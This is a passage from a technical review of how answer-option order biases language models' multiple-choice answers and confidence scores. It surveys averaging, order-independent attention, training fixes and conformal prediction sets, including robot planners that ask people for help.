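|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 16 bits | 67.4 → 71.3% | 0.914 → 0.797 | 0.240 → 0.084 | 0.777 → 0.796 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4 bits | 61.8 → 66.7% | 0.902 → 0.748 | 0.284 → 0.086 | 0.750 → 0.782 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16 bits | 49.4 → 54.7% | 0.676 → 0.579 | 0.182 → 0.032 | 0.687 → 0.721 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4 bits | 35.1 → 47.7% | 0.683 → 0.391 | 0.332 → 0.087 | 0.560 → 0.658 |
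| Qwen3-0.6B, 3 bits | 25.4 → 26.0% | 0.767 → 0.314 | 0.514 → 0.054 | 0.499 → 0.518 |

Averaging greatly reduced the calibration error (ECE). In the two 16-bit models, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so it falls when confidence drops or accuracy rises. Lower confidence accounts for 65% of the improvement in the smaller model and 75% in the larger one, and higher accuracy accounts for the rest. Most of the improvement therefore comes from flattening the probabilities, as in the X and Y example. A temperature fitted on labelled answers can also flatten them, with only one request per question.

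The bottom row shows that scores can have a low ECE and still be nearly useless for deciding when to abstain. At 3 bits, the small model was almost guessing. Averaging cut its ECE from 0.514 to 0.054 by lowering its confidence to near 25%, but its AUROC stayed close to 0.5.

The ranking gains are more interesting because temperature scaling usually changes AUROC very little. AUROC rose by 0.034 and 0.019 for the 16-bit models and by 0.098 for the small model at 4 bits, whose letter preference was much stronger than at 16 bits. However, AUROC fell slightly when Ren and colleagues averaged PaLM-2's scores over all 24 orders. Their options were the model's own sampled answers, so some lists may have had no right answer or several versions of it, and averaging cannot fix either problem.

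Agreement between orders, measured as the share of the four rotations that gave the same answer as the average, ranked the answers almost as well as the averaged probability. Its AUROC was 0.795 for the 16-bit Qwen3-1.7B and 0.705 for the smaller model. A developer without access to letter probabilities could compute a similar score by choosing the final answer by majority vote and counting how many rotations gave that answer.

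### More orders or more precise weights

Someone running a model on their own computer can save memory by storing its weights with fewer bits, and could spend the savings on asking each question in more orders. Khan and colleagues put both on one scale. The cost of $K$ orders with $b$-bit weights, measured in single passes of the 16-bit model, is

$$\text{cost} = K \times \frac{b + 0.25}{16}$$

The 0.25 covers a scaling factor stored with each group of 64 weights. The main choices compare as follows:

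| Weights and orders | Cost | Accuracy, Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, one order | 1.00 | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| 6 bits, one order | 0.39 | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| 6 bits, two orders | 0.78 | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| 4 bits, four orders | 1.06 | 47.8% | 66.8% |
| 6 bits, four orders | 1.56 | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 16 bits, four orders | 4.00 | 54.8% | 71.2% |

Averaging over two orders with 6-bit weights took less compute than running one order with 16-bit weights and was three to four points more accurate. Below 6 bits, the accuracy lost to lower precision outweighed the gain from more orders. The best choice is therefore 6-bit weights with as many orders as the compute budget allows, up to four, or 4-bit weights with a single order if the budget can't cover even one 6-bit pass. Most of the gain came from the second order, which at 16 bits added 3.5 and 3.2 points, out of total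 gains of 5.3 and 3.8 with all four orders.

That rule maximises accuracy, but the best use of a budget can be different for confidence scores. Four 4-bit orders use about the same budget as one 16-bit order, and for Qwen3-0.6B they lowered ECE from 0.182 to 0.087 but lowered AUROC from 0.687 to 0.658. A developer who looked only at ECE would choose the 4-bit version, even though it is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Four 6-bit orders avoid this trade-off, with an ECE of 0.033 and an AUROC of 0.718, nearly the same as four 16-bit orders.

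The exact budget limits depend on the software. The compression was simulated with simple rounding, and the formula treats every weight as compressed, although part of each model stayed at 16 bits. Including that part raises the formula's value for a 6-bit pass from 0.39 to 0.50–0.55. However, software that processes several orders together can read the weights once for all of them, so the extra orders use much less of the budget.

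Both models are also very small. Larger models are usually less sensitive to option order, and for GPT-6.1 Sol, reordering MMLU options changed the answer no more often than repeating the question. For a model like this, averaging over orders would do little more than averaging repeated answers, at the same extra cost per request.

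## Scoring methods and training that do not depend on order

Averaging and PriDe are meant to remove the order effect from letter probabilities that already contain it. Other methods are meant to prevent the effect by presenting one option at a time, changing how the model processes the list, or training the model on many orders.

### Six ways to ask the same question

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested several of these ideas on 1,140 questions from MMLU and 1,172 from ARC-Challenge, with four fairly small models. Two of their methods replace the usual single prompt with lettered options. In one, the model writes a free answer before it is given any options, then picks the matching option in a second request. In the other, the model scores each option from 0 to 100 in a separate prompt containing only the question and that option, and the option with the highest score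 is taken as the answer.

| Accuracy on MMLU | Requests | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 59.1% | 74.3% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 1 | 86.8% | 89.1% | 65.6% | 75.3% |
| Majority vote over four rotations | 4 | 85.4% | 82.1% | 61.9% | 75.2% |
| Majority vote, with reasoning | 4 | 90.3% | 88.9% | 70.7% | 78.4% |
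| Free answer first, then options | 2 | 83.1% | 81.6% | 59.4% | 68.5% |
| One option at a time | 4 | 85.9% | 82.5% | 55.9% | 67.5% |

Reasoning raised accuracy by about seven points for GPT-4.1 mini and Llama. Claude's gain of 2.3 points is mostly an artefact, because the software could not extract an answer letter from 35 of its direct replies and counted them as wrong. Among the replies with a readable letter, Claude's accuracy was 87.2% both with and without reasoning. Voting over rotations added 0.3 to 2.8 points to direct answers. When the models reasoned first, voting added three to five points for every model except GPT-4.1 mini.

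When the models answered directly, the flip rate on MMLU was 20.3% for GPT-4.1 mini, 22.5% for Claude, 31.2% for Qwen and 54.7% for Llama. Hosted models sometimes change an answer by chance even at a temperature of 0, so some of these flips may not be due to order.

Reasoning raised Llama's accuracy by 6.5 points and cut its RStd from 5.56 to 0.81, but its flip rate fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%. Dividing RStd by the flip rate gives the unevenness of Llama's accuracy across the letters on the questions that flipped, which fell from about 10 points to 1.5. Llama still changed its answer on more than half the questions, but its accuracy no longer depended much on which letter marked the right answer. RStd alone would therefore understate how much option order still affected Llama's answers.

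Answering before seeing the options had mixed effects as well:

| MMLU | Direct: flip rate / RStd | Free answer first: flip rate / RStd |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.3% / 2.0 | 12.6% / 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% / 0.4 | 16.5% / 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% / 2.3 | 31.8% / 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.7% / 5.6 | 49.4% / 8.8 |

For GPT-4.1 mini, the flip rate and RStd both improved while accuracy stayed the same. For Claude and Llama, the flip rate fell but RStd rose. Llama ran on a different hosted service for the second method, which may account for part of its change. On ARC-Challenge, the flip rate rose for three of the four models.

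Answers still flip because the second request, which asks the model to match its free answer to an option, also uses a lettered list. When Hanna and Feng kept each free answer fixed and rotated only the options in the matching step, Llama matched the same written answer to different options on 49% of the questions. Replacing the model with text-matching software in this step reduced the flip rate to zero, because the software ignores option order. But GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy also fell, from 81.6% to 46.7%, partly because the software found no match for 155 answers. Free answers often use different words from the options they agree with.

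### What one option at a time costs

Pointwise scoring rates each option separately, so option order cannot affect the result. However, it beat direct answers in only three of the eight combinations of model and test, and its advantage in one of those, Claude on MMLU, disappears when unreadable direct replies are excluded.

Tied scores are one reason. All the models except Claude gave nearly all their scores in multiples of 5, so several options often shared the top score. For Qwen on MMLU, the right option tied for the top score on 18.8% of the questions. Qwen's accuracy would have been 59.6% if every such tie had been broken in favor of a wrong option, and 78.3% if every one had been broken in favor of the right option. P(True) comes from token probabilities and will rarely produce an exact tie, but choosing between options scored 0.998 and 0.997 is not much better founded than breaking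 a tie.

Only about a third of the errors that Qwen and Llama made with pointwise scoring came from ties between the right option and a wrong one. In the rest, the model scored a wrong option higher than the right one. On at least half of the MMLU questions, Llama scored at least one wrong option as high as the right one or higher. An option that looks acceptable alone may look worse beside a better one, but pointwise scoring doesn't let the model compare them.

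Some options also make no sense on their own. In Hanna and Feng's sample, 78 MMLU questions had an option such as "all of the above". On these questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy was 53.8% with pointwise scoring and 75.6% with direct answers, and pointwise scoring lowered the other models' accuracy by between 12 and 23 points. On the remaining 1,062 questions, the published figures imply that pointwise scoring was 2.4 points better than direct answers for GPT-4.1 mini but 5.8 points worse for Qwen. Open questions mostly avoid this problem, but they can still produce ties and still lack a comparison between options.

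Those 78 questions also produced a false sign of position bias. One of these options was the right answer in 41 of them, and in 37 of those 41 it was at D. GPT-4.1 mini's pointwise accuracy was therefore only 77.4% on questions whose right answer was at D, against 84–87% at the other letters, although the model never saw the options' letters or positions. Without those questions, accuracy at D was 82.6%. RStd can mislead in this way whenever a tester computes it from a single order, because each letter is then the right answer to a different set of questions.

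### Letter preference in a yes/no prompt

In Ren and colleagues' pointwise prompt, "Yes" is always option A, so a preference for that letter raises every candidate's score.

Suppose the preference is 0.7 to 0.3, as in the X and Y example, and the same multiplication formula applies:

| Belief that the answer is right | "Yes" at A | "Yes" at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

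The likelier answer has the higher score in both columns. A fixed letter preference multiplies every answer's odds by the same number, which leaves the ranking and AUROC unchanged. But it worsens calibration and affects decisions based on a threshold. A system that acts above 0.6 would accept the first answer in one layout and reject it in the other. Asking in both layouts and taking the geometric mean of the odds recovers 0.60 and 0.30, but requires a second request per candidate. If the preference varies from question to question, the ranking also gets worse.

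*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) describes a test in which Llama 2 labeled short texts as positive or negative. The model kept choosing B when the two options swapped places. This preference disappeared when the options were written as "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative".

Swapping letters does not remove a preference for the word "yes". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that a single token carries the verdict, the answer word and the printed position. To separate them, the study tests every combination of reversing the question, swapping the labels and swapping the order. It also describes a preference for the affirmative verdict itself, which changing the labels or order cannot expose. The study's dilemmas have no right answers, but the design would work equally well for a factual claim.

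No single correction for yes/no bias will suit every model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

Another way to score answers is to drop the option letters and use the probabilities of the answer words. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "True" and "False", including those with a space in front. On ARC-Challenge, this gave Phi-2 an ECE of 0.064 with one prompt and 0.080 with another, compared with 0.134 for length-normalised likelihood. For an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the second prompt worked better, but ECE was still 0.320. Calibration still depends on the wording and the model when the letters are removed.

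### Hiding the order from the model

A model can also process a whole list without receiving information about its order. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) does this with Set-Based Prompting, which changes two parts of the model's computation but none of its weights.

In a language model, each token gathers information from the tokens before it through a step called attention. In simplified form, the output for token $i$ is

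$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j M_{ij}\, \alpha_{ij}\, W_V \left(x_j + p(i,j)\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector for token $j$ and $p(i,j)$ encodes its position. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how much token $j$ counts, $W_V$ is a learned matrix, and the mask $M_{ij}$ is 1 if token $i$ may use token $j$ and 0 if it may not. A sum comes out the same whatever order its terms are in. Order can therefore enter only through the positions and the mask, and Set-Based Prompting changes both:

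1. Every option starts at the same position number. If the question ends at position 12, "Canberra" starts at 13 whether it is listed first or last.
2. The tokens of an option can use the question and the earlier tokens of the same option, but not the other options.
3. The text after the list continues from the end of the longest option and can use everything before it.

The model then computes the same internal vectors for each option, and for the text that follows, whatever order the options are in. This independence from order is exact and takes only one pass through the model. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a text interface doesn't give.

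The guarantee also rules out answer letters, because labeling the first option A and the second B puts the order back into the text. McIlroy-Young and colleagues instead put each option in quotation marks and chose the one whose text the model was most likely to write. When they restored the labels on part of MMLU, accuracy rose but the guarantee no longer held. Scoring by text therefore keeps order out of a confidence score but brings back the length and wording effects that letters were meant to avoid.

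Accuracy usually stayed within the range produced by reordering the options. Compared with all 24 option orders on MMLU, the Llama 2 models did at least as well as in a typical order, but Llama 3 did only as well as in its worst order. The researchers suggest that the model loses information when it processes each option without reference to the others, and that it has never seen such input in training.

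Training can address the second problem. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions in the new format. The choice of training objective decided the result. Raising the probability of the right answer made accuracy worse, while a margin loss made it much better:

$$L = \max\left(0,\; m - \left(p - \max_k n_k\right)\right)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the average log probability per token of the right answer, and $n_k$ is that of wrong answer $k$. The loss reaches zero once the right answer leads every wrong one by the margin $m$. On CommonsenseQA, which was not in the training data, the trained model answered more questions correctly than the untrained model did in the better of two option orders. However, the loss does not train the size of the lead to match the chance of being right.

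### Eight methods on one model

The same idea suits decision models such as Jev and Laya better, because they don't need letters. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, call it tree attention and compare it with seven other methods. Their baseline is a Qwen3-1.7B model with its word-prediction layer replaced by one that scores each option directly:

$$p(a) = \text{softmax}_a\left(\tau \cos(W_q h_r,\; W_k h_a)\right)$$

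The vector $h_a$ comes from the end of option $a$, and $h_r$ comes from a token that attends to the whole prompt. The matrices $W_q$ and $W_k$ and the scale $\tau$ are learned. An option scores well if the two vectors point the same way after the matrices transform them.

The table gives averages over seven datasets with between 4 and 151 options. The last column is the average accuracy minus the share of questions the model got right in every order tested.

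| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy lost in the worst order |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.9% | 10.4 points |
| PriDe | 67.9% | 12.5 points |
| Two rounds of training with shuffled options | 68.6% | 9.8 points |
| Average over eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 points |
| Shortlist, then average over its rotations | 68.5% | 0 |
| Each option encoded without the question | 60.5% | 0 |
| Tree attention, no retraining | 66.8% | 0 |
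| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0 |

Training with tree attention removed the order effect without lowering average accuracy, and it needed only one pass per question. The shortlist method matched both results but processed 14 to 32 times as many tokens. PriDe made the order effect worse mainly on three small datasets, where it had few questions for estimating the preference. It changed almost nothing on MMLU. Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the order effect in their baseline is specific to each question, so a single correction per position cannot remove it.

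Encoding each option without the question lowered accuracy by more than seven points. On questions with a negation ("which is NOT ..."), accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the baseline. Tree attention avoids this loss because it encodes each option with access to the question and lets the model compare all the options at the final token.

Option order can have a very large effect when the list is long. Liu and colleagues found that the worst-case accuracy of OpenAI's Decisions API was 97.8% of its average accuracy with 4 options, but 44.2% with 151. Some of that drop comes from the test itself, because the researchers tried as many orders as there were options. A question with 151 options therefore had 151 chances to go wrong, while a question with 4 options had 4.

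Tree attention does not stop probability dispersion, and it cannot help when the right answer is missing from the options. The study measured only which answers the model chose, so it is still unknown whether the probabilities match accuracy.

### Training towards the average of many orders

Developers who cannot alter a model's attention can train a second model to imitate its average over many orders. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* averages a large model's probabilities over all 24 orders of four options and trains a much smaller student to reproduce that average from a single order. The training loss is

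$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,s}\left[\text{KL}\left(\bar{p}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, s)\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is a question, $s$ a random order and $\bar{p}$ the averaged probabilities. The KL divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The student has the same target in every order, so it learns to ignore order, and the method needs no answer key.

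The teacher was Llama 2 7B, and the student had 330 million parameters. The questions came from RACE++, a set of English reading comprehension exams. The right-hand column shows the average total variation between two orders.

| System | Accuracy | Movement between orders |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, one order | 61.2% | 0.67 |
| Teacher, average of 24 orders | 68.3% | 0 |
| Student alone | 47.9% | 0.11 |
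| Student given one answer from the teacher | 68.1% | 0.25 |

The student model was too weak to answer the questions on its own. When given one sampled answer from the teacher, it almost matched the average over 24 option orders. The teacher's sampled answers were right only 58.4% of the time, so the student corrected many of them. But the student could not become fully stable, because the teacher's answer still depended on option order.

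The method also works when the teacher returns only text, using about 32 sampled answers per training question in place of probabilities. It needs a training set for each kind of question, with about 30,000 examples for RACE++ and 2,000 for an easier task of comparing summaries. Plain averaging shifts probabilities towards an even split, and a student that learns its target well will also reproduce that shift.

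The same experiments support the view that letter preferences differ between questions. For Llama 2 7B, a single correction for all questions lowered the movement between orders only from 0.67 to 0.58. A separate correction for each question lowered it to 0.35, but required running all 24 orders, so it saved no computation.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, can train for consistency directly. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, give the model each question in its four rotations and in reverse order, and sample several answers per order. Leaving aside small terms for length and format, the reward is

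$$r = r_{\text{right}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{agree}}$$

The first term is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The second is +1 if the answer matches the most common choice across all five orders and −1 otherwise, including when there is a tie. Training then compares each reward with the average over all five orders, so an answer gains nothing from being typical of one favourable order. In tests on seven benchmarks, the method reduced selection bias more than existing corrections did and kept accuracy high.

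The agreement term can make some mistakes harder to detect, which matters for abstention. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a wrong answer earns −0.5 if it matches the most common choice and −1.5 if it doesn't. When a model gets a question wrong in most orders, this term pushes it to be wrong in all of them. Right answers still earn more, but if the model cannot learn to answer the question, it may settle on the same wrong answer in every order, so disagreement between orders would no longer reveal the mistake.

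### What shuffled training did for Laya

Shuffling the options during ordinary training is much simpler. The Maya study trained Laya, a decision model with 421 million parameters, on 2,818 extra questions with shuffled options. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 86.3%. Taking a vote among the original model's answers across several option orders raised accuracy only to 69.7%, at 4.1 times the computation.

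Shuffling was not the reason for the gain in accuracy. *Maya a1* includes a version trained on the same questions in a fixed order, and it did just as well:

| Model | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Laya | 25.8% | 69.1% |
| Extra training, fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% |
| Extra training, shuffled | 7.2% | 86.3% |
| Extra training, shuffled, order hidden | 0.5% | 86.0% |

The extra questions taught Laya the tasks in the test. The same language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote both the training and the test questions, so some of the gain may come from Laya learning that model's style. A second language model agreed with 94% to 99% of the test labels, which suggests that the labels were mostly correct.

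Most of the fall in the flip rate also came from the new questions. Shuffling accounts for 4.2 points in the table, but repeated training runs gave flip rates of 7.2% to 9.6% (average 8.5%) with shuffling and 8.6% to 13.8% (average 11.3%) without it. The benefit of shuffling is therefore probably closer to three points, though seven runs are too few to be sure. The last row uses the same layout as tree attention, which clearly affects the flip rate.

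A further test gave the models twelve options with identical descriptions, so the options differed only in position and name. Laya gave the highest-scoring position 4.9 times the probability of the lowest-scoring one. The ratio was 2.2 after shuffled training, 1.4 after training in a fixed order and 1.2 with the order hidden. The model trained on shuffled options therefore still clearly favoured certain positions when the descriptions were identical. Hiding the order did not remove a separate bias towards certain option names.

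Voting helped little because Laya made mostly the same mistakes in every order. Many of the questions were in languages it handled poorly. Its accuracy was 41.6% on questions where its answer changed with the option order and 78.6% on the others, so a change was a useful warning even when voting could not correct the answer.

Low confidence also partly predicted which questions would flip. Among the third of questions with Laya's lowest confidence, 53.9% flipped, compared with 7.6% among the third with its highest. That confidence is an average over all the orders, which isn't available to a system that asks each question only once. After the shuffled training, 761 of the 951 questions had confidence high enough for Laya's original top third, and only 0.7% of those flipped.

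### Choosing one order for each question

The last approach leaves the model's order preference in place and makes sure that it always sees the same order. Jiao, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks*, train a small network called EMBER to pick that order. It works in four steps:

1. EMBER reads the question and the options without any information about their places.
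2. It scores all 24 possible orders of the four options and picks the highest.
3. The language model answers the question with the options in that order.
4. The software assigns each letter's probability back to the option that had the letter.

EMBER picks the same order however a user lists the options, so the language model sees the same prompt and gives the same probabilities. Ties between the top scores would break this consistency, so an extra term in the training loss keeps the scores apart. Without that term, the share of questions that Llama 2 7B got right in every order fell from 39.4% to 12.9%.

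EMBER uses questions with known answers to learn which option orders help the model most. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 52.2% to 57.4%, while PriDe raised it to 53.9%. This comparison somewhat favours EMBER, because PriDe does not learn from correct answers. EMBER also raised the share of science and technology questions that the model answered correctly in every order from 28.6% to 48.3%.

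EMBER's gain comes from using the bias. Jiao and colleagues found that it tends to move right answers to the letters where the language model does best. To do that, the network must partly predict which option is right, so the resulting probability mixes its prediction with the language model's own estimate and letter preference. The paper reports accuracy and robustness to reordering but not calibration. EMBER also becomes impractical for long lists of options because it has to score every possible order.

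Sorting the options alphabetically would pass the same stability test without any training. Every order a user typed would produce the same prompt, so the flip rate would be zero. The letter preference would remain and would favour whichever answers the sorting placed at the preferred letter.

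## Prediction sets with a stated error rate

Sorting the options or hiding their order makes a score repeatable, but the developer still doesn't know how often the system will be wrong. In conformal prediction, the developer picks an error rate, such as 10%, and uses labelled questions to work out how low an option's letter probability can be before the system discards it. The system then returns the set of remaining options instead of a single answer. Under certain conditions, the set leaves out the right option no more often than the chosen rate, even if the letter probabilities are biased or badly calibrated.

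### Choosing the cut

The standard version has four steps:

1. The model answers $n$ questions with known answers, and the software records the probability $p_i$ of each right letter.
2. Each question gets the score $s_i = 1 - p_i$, which is high when the model gave the right answer little probability.
3. For a target error rate $\alpha$, the software sorts the scores and takes the $k$-th smallest as $\hat{q}$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
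4. For a new question, it keeps every option with a letter probability of at least $1 - \hat{q}$, the cut.

Coverage is the share of questions whose set contains the right option. If $C(x)$ is the set for question $x$ and $y$ is the right option, then

$$P(y \in C(x)) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled questions and the new one is equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any rank among all $n+1$ scores. The chance that it is no higher than the $k$-th smallest labelled score is at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1 - \alpha$.

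Suppose a model gave the correct letters for nine labelled questions probabilities of 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.75, 0.64, 0.52, 0.20 and 0.05. In the Australian capitals example, Canberra had 0.64, Sydney 0.24, Melbourne 0.09 and Perth 0.03.

| Target coverage | $k$ | Cut | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 0.52 | Canberra |
| 80% | 8 | 0.20 | Canberra, Sydney |
| 90% | 9 | 0.05 | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne |
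| 95% | 10 | none | all four |

There is no tenth score, so nine examples cannot support a 95% target except by keeping everything.

In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) tried this on 16 MMLU subjects with the open-weight model LLaMA-13B. They averaged the letter probabilities over ten prompts with different solved examples, then randomly split each subject's questions into halves for calibration and testing. Average coverage met the 90% target in every subject. Sets were larger in subjects where the model was less accurate, such as formal logic, and the model's top answer was more often right when the set was small.

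The method also works without letter probabilities. Ye (2025), in *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control*, used the share of 20 sampled replies that chose each option. With a 10% target, the error rates on MMLU were 8.8% to 9.1%. When Llama 3.1 8B was allowed a 50% error rate, its sets held 0.66 options on average, so at least a third were empty, meaning that even the most likely option fell below the cut.

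### KnowNo and robots that ask for help

KnowNo, a conformal method for robot planners, used lettered candidates before Ren, Zhao and colleagues did. Ren, Dixit and colleagues published it in July 2023 in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In their example, a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The robot should ask which bowl the person means, because metal may be unsafe in a microwave.

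KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model reads a list of the objects present and the instruction, and writes four different plans.
2. The software adds "an option not listed here" and shuffles the five options.
3. It reads the probability of each letter and keeps the options above a cut based on 400 labelled scenarios.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose from the remaining options.
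5. If the right choice is "an option not listed here", the person supplies the action. If the set doesn't contain the right choice at all, the person stops the robot.

The basic coverage formula is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, and an unlucky draw can produce a cut that is too high. KnowNo allows for this with a bound that applies to the one set the developer has:

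$$P(y \in C(x) \mid \text{calibration set}) \ge \text{Beta}^{-1}_{N+1-v,\,v}(\delta), \quad v = \lfloor (N+1)\hat{\epsilon} \rfloor$$

Here $N$ is the number of scenarios, $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the error rate used to set the cut, and the right-hand side is the coverage that a fraction $1-\delta$ of calibration sets will reach. With 400 scenarios and $\delta = 0.01$, a developer who wants 85% coverage has to aim for about 89% when setting the cut.

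For tasks with several steps, the score uses the lowest probability that the model gave to the right option at any step. The same cutoff then applies at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

The researchers compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options from the most likely down until their probabilities reach a chosen total. They tuned that total in simulation so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often. In the first task below, a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to a person's tastes, which the prompt only partly revealed. In the second, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen. The language model was PaLM-2L.

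| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Help requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo succeeded in 37 of 50 sorting trials, or 74%, and 50 trials are too few to distinguish that rate from 75%. In the kitchen, the plans met the target, but task completion was nine points below it. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and a robot can still fail to carry out a correct one. The robot also relied heavily on a person, asking for help in 58% of individual steps and in nearly every trial of the sorting task.

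Scoring the option letters also worked better than scoring the full text. In a simulated test with vague numbers such as "a few blocks", KnowNo asked for help 79% of the time when it used letter probabilities and every time when it used the probability of the written plan, with or without correcting for length.

The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. Suppose the person in the kitchen task chose wrongly in a tenth of the cases where the correct option was offered. If the sets that led to requests had the same coverage as the rest, the share of correct plans would fall from 87% to about 81%, below the target.

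### The price of a letter preference

Ren, Dixit and colleagues also ran the kitchen scenarios, without the physical robot, on GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), which strongly favoured options D and E over A and B. It still chose the right plan 87% of the time with help, above the 85% target. But its prediction sets averaged 2.50 options and it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 2.22 options and 67% of cases for PaLM-2L.

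The X/Y model from earlier, which believes the right answer with probability 0.6 and prefers A to B by 0.7 to 0.3, shows how a bias leads to more requests. Suppose every question is like this one, the right answer is at A half the time, and the target is 90%:

| | No letter preference | Preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.60 in both orders | 0.78 at A, 0.39 at B |
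| Cut | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Set when the right answer is at A | right answer | right answer |
| Set when the right answer is at B | right answer | both answers |
| Requests for help | 0% | 50% |

Coverage is 100% in both columns, but the biased model needs help on half the questions. Removing the preference with PriDe before calibration would restore the results in the first column. The gap between GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2L may also have other causes, since the models differ in more than their letter preferences. Testing one model with and without a correction would isolate the effect of the bias.

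### When calibration and use differ

Now suppose the labelled questions always list the right answer first. Every right answer gets 0.78, so the cutoff is 0.78. In use, the right answer comes second and gets 0.39, so the system always drops it. Coverage falls from 100% to zero, although the questions and the model are the same.

In this case the wrong answer, at 0.61, also falls below the cut. The set is empty, so a system like KnowNo would ask for help. The failure is harder to notice if the right letter's score varies across the calibration questions. If the model gave the right letter only 0.50 on slightly more than a tenth of them, the cut for a 90% target would be 0.50. The set would then contain only the wrong answer, and the system would act on it without asking.

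Software can easily create such a mismatch. A developer might calibrate on exam questions, where the right answer can be in any position, and then use a program that always lists the model's main answer as option A. Ordinary benchmark tests would not reveal the problem. For example, Li and colleagues note that MMLU spreads its right answers evenly over the four positions, so two random halves of it have nearly the same mix of positions. Shuffling the options in both calibration and use, as KnowNo does, avoids the mismatch.

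Recent models are still sensitive enough to option order for this to matter. *Consider, Then Choose* reports that shuffling the options changed 31.4% to 54.9% of the answers that five fine-tuned decision models gave on MMLU-Pro, though each model repeated its answer when the order stayed the same. Nobody seems to have published a direct test that calibrates with one option order and measures coverage with another.

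The closest evidence comes from changes to how a model runs. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models with three levels of numerical precision and four temperatures. They ran the models at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, with a coverage target of 90%:

| Calibration settings | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA |
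|---|---|---|
| Same as in use | 90.2% | 91.2% |
| Different, average | 63.9% | 82.7% |
| Different, worst | 50.8% | 78.9% |

In the capitals example, temperature alone can do this. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.5 raises Canberra's probability from 0.64 to 0.86 and reduces Sydney's from 0.24 to 0.12. With a cutoff of 0.20 chosen at the original temperature, Sydney drops out of the set. If Sydney were the right answer, the set would no longer contain it, even though the model still ranks the cities in the same order.

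Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple rule for predicting how a mismatch will affect coverage, and some mismatches raised it. Their simplest remedy is to calibrate separately for each setting and use the lowest cut. This protects coverage in every setting tested but makes the sets larger. The same approach applies to option order. For the X/Y model, the cuts are 0.78 and 0.39, and using 0.39 keeps the right answer in the set in either position.

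Changing the prompt can also invalidate a guaranteed error limit. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, used a related method to limit the error rate to 10% among the questions a system chooses to answer. They report that setting the threshold again after a prompt change can restore the guarantee.

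A change of subject can also lower coverage. When Kumar and colleagues calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics, coverage was about 83% instead of 90%. For related subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge, coverage was closer to 90%. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new subject, which improved coverage on data derived from MMLU. This method compares questions by meaning, so it would probably not detect a change in how the same questions list their options.

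### What the average leaves out

Even with matching questions, coverage is an average, and a system that acts only on one-option sets depends on the error rate of those sets alone. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) measured both. Coverage was within 0.6 points of the target in all 24 settings. With a 90% target, however, the one-option sets from a Qwen model were right less often:

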